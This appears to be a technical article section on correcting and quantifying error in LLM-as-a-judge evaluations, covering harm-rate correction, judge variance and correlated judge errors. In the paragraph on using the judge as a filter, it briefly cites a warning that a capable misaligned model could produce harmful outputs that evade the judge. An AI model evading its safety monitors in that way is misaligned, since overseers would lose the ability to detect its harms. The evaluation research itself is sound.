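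Proper scoring rules have the same problem. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that they reward good forecasts of the observation, which may be bad forecasts of the truth. Ferro's solution is a corrected score whose average, for any given truth, equals the score that a perfect observation would have produced. For the Brier score, a formula that meets this condition is

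$$p^2+(1-2p)\,\frac{\hat z-f}{s-f}$$

where $\hat z$ is 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 otherwise. The fraction replaces the true outcome and equals it on average. Single scores can fall below 0 or above 1, so only the average over many outputs means anything.

For numerical forecasts, *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) gives the corresponding correction to the logarithmic score of a normal distribution, which is to subtract $\omega^2$ from the squared error. It also proposes a less noisy score that averages over the true values that are plausible given the measurement, but to use this score the evaluator also has to know how the true values are distributed.

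### Correcting a harm rate

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and that a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, for a total of 1,089 flags. The reported rate is therefore about 1.09%, or about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are wrong.

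If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the correction is to solve the formula for the reported rate $r$ backwards:

$$\hat p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.01089-0.01}{0.9-0.01}=0.001$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges and shows that a raw score is too high when the event is rare and too low when it is common. For the judge in this example, false positives and misses cancel out only when 9.1% of outputs are harmful.

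The evaluator can only estimate the judge's error rates, and for rare events the result depends almost entirely on one of them.

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.10% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.21% |
| 1.1% | 90% | −0.01% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.11% |

A mistake of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while a ten-point mistake in the sensitivity hardly matters. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

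$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+p^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that the judge labels, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs, according to people, that the evaluator uses to measure the judge's error rates. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. With 500 human labels of each type, the other two terms give a standard error of 0.6 percentage points if 30% of outputs are harmful, which is fine for most purposes. If 0.1% are harmful, the standard error is still 0.5 points, or five times the rate being estimated.

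To reduce the uncertainty to 0.02 points, people would have to label about 310,000 harmless outputs. If they labeled a random sample of outputs and ignored the judge, they would need only about 25,000 labels for the same precision.

The judge works better here as a filter. People can check the 1,089 flagged outputs, confirm that 90 are harmful, and divide 90 by the sensitivity, which gives an estimate of 100 harmful outputs in 100,000. This estimate doesn't depend on the false positive rate, and its standard error from sampling is about 0.01 percentage points. Its weak point is the sensitivity, which the evaluator has to measure on known harmful outputs that may be easier to recognize than the ones the model produces. Angell and colleagues, whose estimates of rare failures also depend on a judge, warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behavior that evades detection.

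A false positive rate of 1% would be good by current standards. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless conversations, GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. A small Qwen3 model with reasoning on had the lowest rate, 3%. A good judge also needs high sensitivity, since one that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. Benchmark conversations may be harder to classify than ordinary ones, but a judge with a 9% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity would flag about 9% of conversations when only 0.1% were harmful.

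### Error rates that depend on the model

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so measuring them once and using them for every model can distort comparisons, even though it saves on expensive human labels. Suppose two models both produce harmful outputs 0.1% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless outputs and 1.3% of the second's, because the second discusses dangerous subjects more openly. Correcting both with the 1% figure gives estimated harm rates of 0.10% and 0.44%. The second model then appears to produce harmful outputs about four times as often, and judging more outputs would only make the evaluator more confident in this wrong conclusion.

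Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this sort in real data. The quantity $s-f$, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging those from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies all other errors. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The estimators did relatively well on mathematics questions, where the judges were better and their error rates differed less between models.

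Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison, which uses up much of the saving. An alternative, called PPI++, starts from human labels of the tested model's own outputs:

$$\hat p=\bar z_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{all}}-r_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here $\bar z_{\text{human}}$ is the harm rate that people found in a labeled sample, and the judge's flags only adjust this rate for how the sample differs from the rest. If people find 12% harmful, and the judge flags 20% of the labeled sample but 18% of all outputs, then with $\lambda=0.5$ the estimate is 11%. The evaluator chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, this estimate degraded much less than the shared correction as J fell.

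These methods still require human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This is usually the case when evaluating the strongest models.

### Items, judges, prompts and repeated runs

A report might give a harm rate of 10% with a margin of error based on the number of test prompts. This leaves out the possibility that another judge, or the same judge with different instructions, would have given 6% or 14%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, separates these sources of variation. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

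$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{NVJR}$$

for $N$ test items, $V$ wordings of the prompt, $J$ judges (now a count) and $R$ repeated runs. Messing runs a small pilot with several of each, estimates the variances and projects which addition would reduce the total most.

| Benchmark | How answers are scored | Most useful additions |
|---|---|---|
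| AILuminate (safety) | Language model judges | Judges, then items |
| Chatbot Arena (which of two answers is better) | Language model judges, compared with human votes | Judges, then prompt wordings |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | Answer key | Items, then prompt wordings |

In the safety tests and a separate test on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so they accounted for only about 9% to 22% of the variance.

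The formula helps explain why the choice of judge dominated the safety results. A benchmark has many items but often only one judge, so the item variance is divided by a large number and the judge variance by 1. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful and judges' overall harm rates differ with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 1,000 items and one judge, the standard error is 3.1 points, ignoring prompt wording and noise. Using 10,000 items reduces it only to 3.0 points, while using three judges and the original 1,000 items reduces it to 2.0. Judges can also disagree more about whether a text is harmful than about whether a multiple-choice answer is B. Messing finds that the hidden error is larger when the task is more subjective and complex.

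MMLU has no judge, so there is no judge variance, and differences between questions are the largest source of variance. The pilot used 200 questions, four prompt wordings, three models and eight repeats. Messing left out a fifth wording, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter and so produced many cut-off responses. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

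In Chatbot Arena, people vote on pairs of answers. Messing had three automated judges score 4,676 pairs with five prompt wordings each, and used the average of all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the target. Intervals from a single combination should have contained this target 95% of the time. They did reasonably well with 100 pairs but contained it only 78% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. This test couldn't detect an error common to all 15 combinations, so a comparison with human votes is more informative. Averaging the combinations raised agreement with people from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges used a five-point scale, but by only 1.3 percentage points when they picked a winner directly.

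Developers can also exploit a single judge by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best score. Messing projects that, at about 3,500 votes per model, a developer with 27 versions would gain an average of 41 rating points with one judge and one wording, 10 with human voting and 7 with averaged judges.

### Errors that judges share

As with the hypothetical models A and B, running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote removes most errors that vary between runs but none that recur in every run.

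Adding different judges reduces the errors specific to each one. But if all of them miss a kind of harm, or all are too strict by an amount $b$, the mean squared error includes $b^2$ no matter how large $N$, $V$, $J$ and $R$ become.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much error judges share. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labeled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. As with correlated repeats of a prompt, this reduces the number of independent votes:

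$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

An unlimited number of such judges would provide only as much information as $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one.

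Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, and when the human majority is narrow, nine judges that choose the other answer may not be wrong. Kohli found that differences in difficulty, estimated from human disagreement, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Judges from different developers have somewhat less correlated errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although here the panel did beat each individual judge. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors.

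Judges that work differently can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent.

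On six of seven sets of graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than people did on average. For essays by English learners, these four judges matched the human score only 13% to 30% of the time, whereas a human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. The judges also agreed with one another more than with people, so a panel of them would have looked reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written instructions didn't mention. An evaluator could detect such an offset by having people score a sample of the essays, and then adjust the judges' scores.
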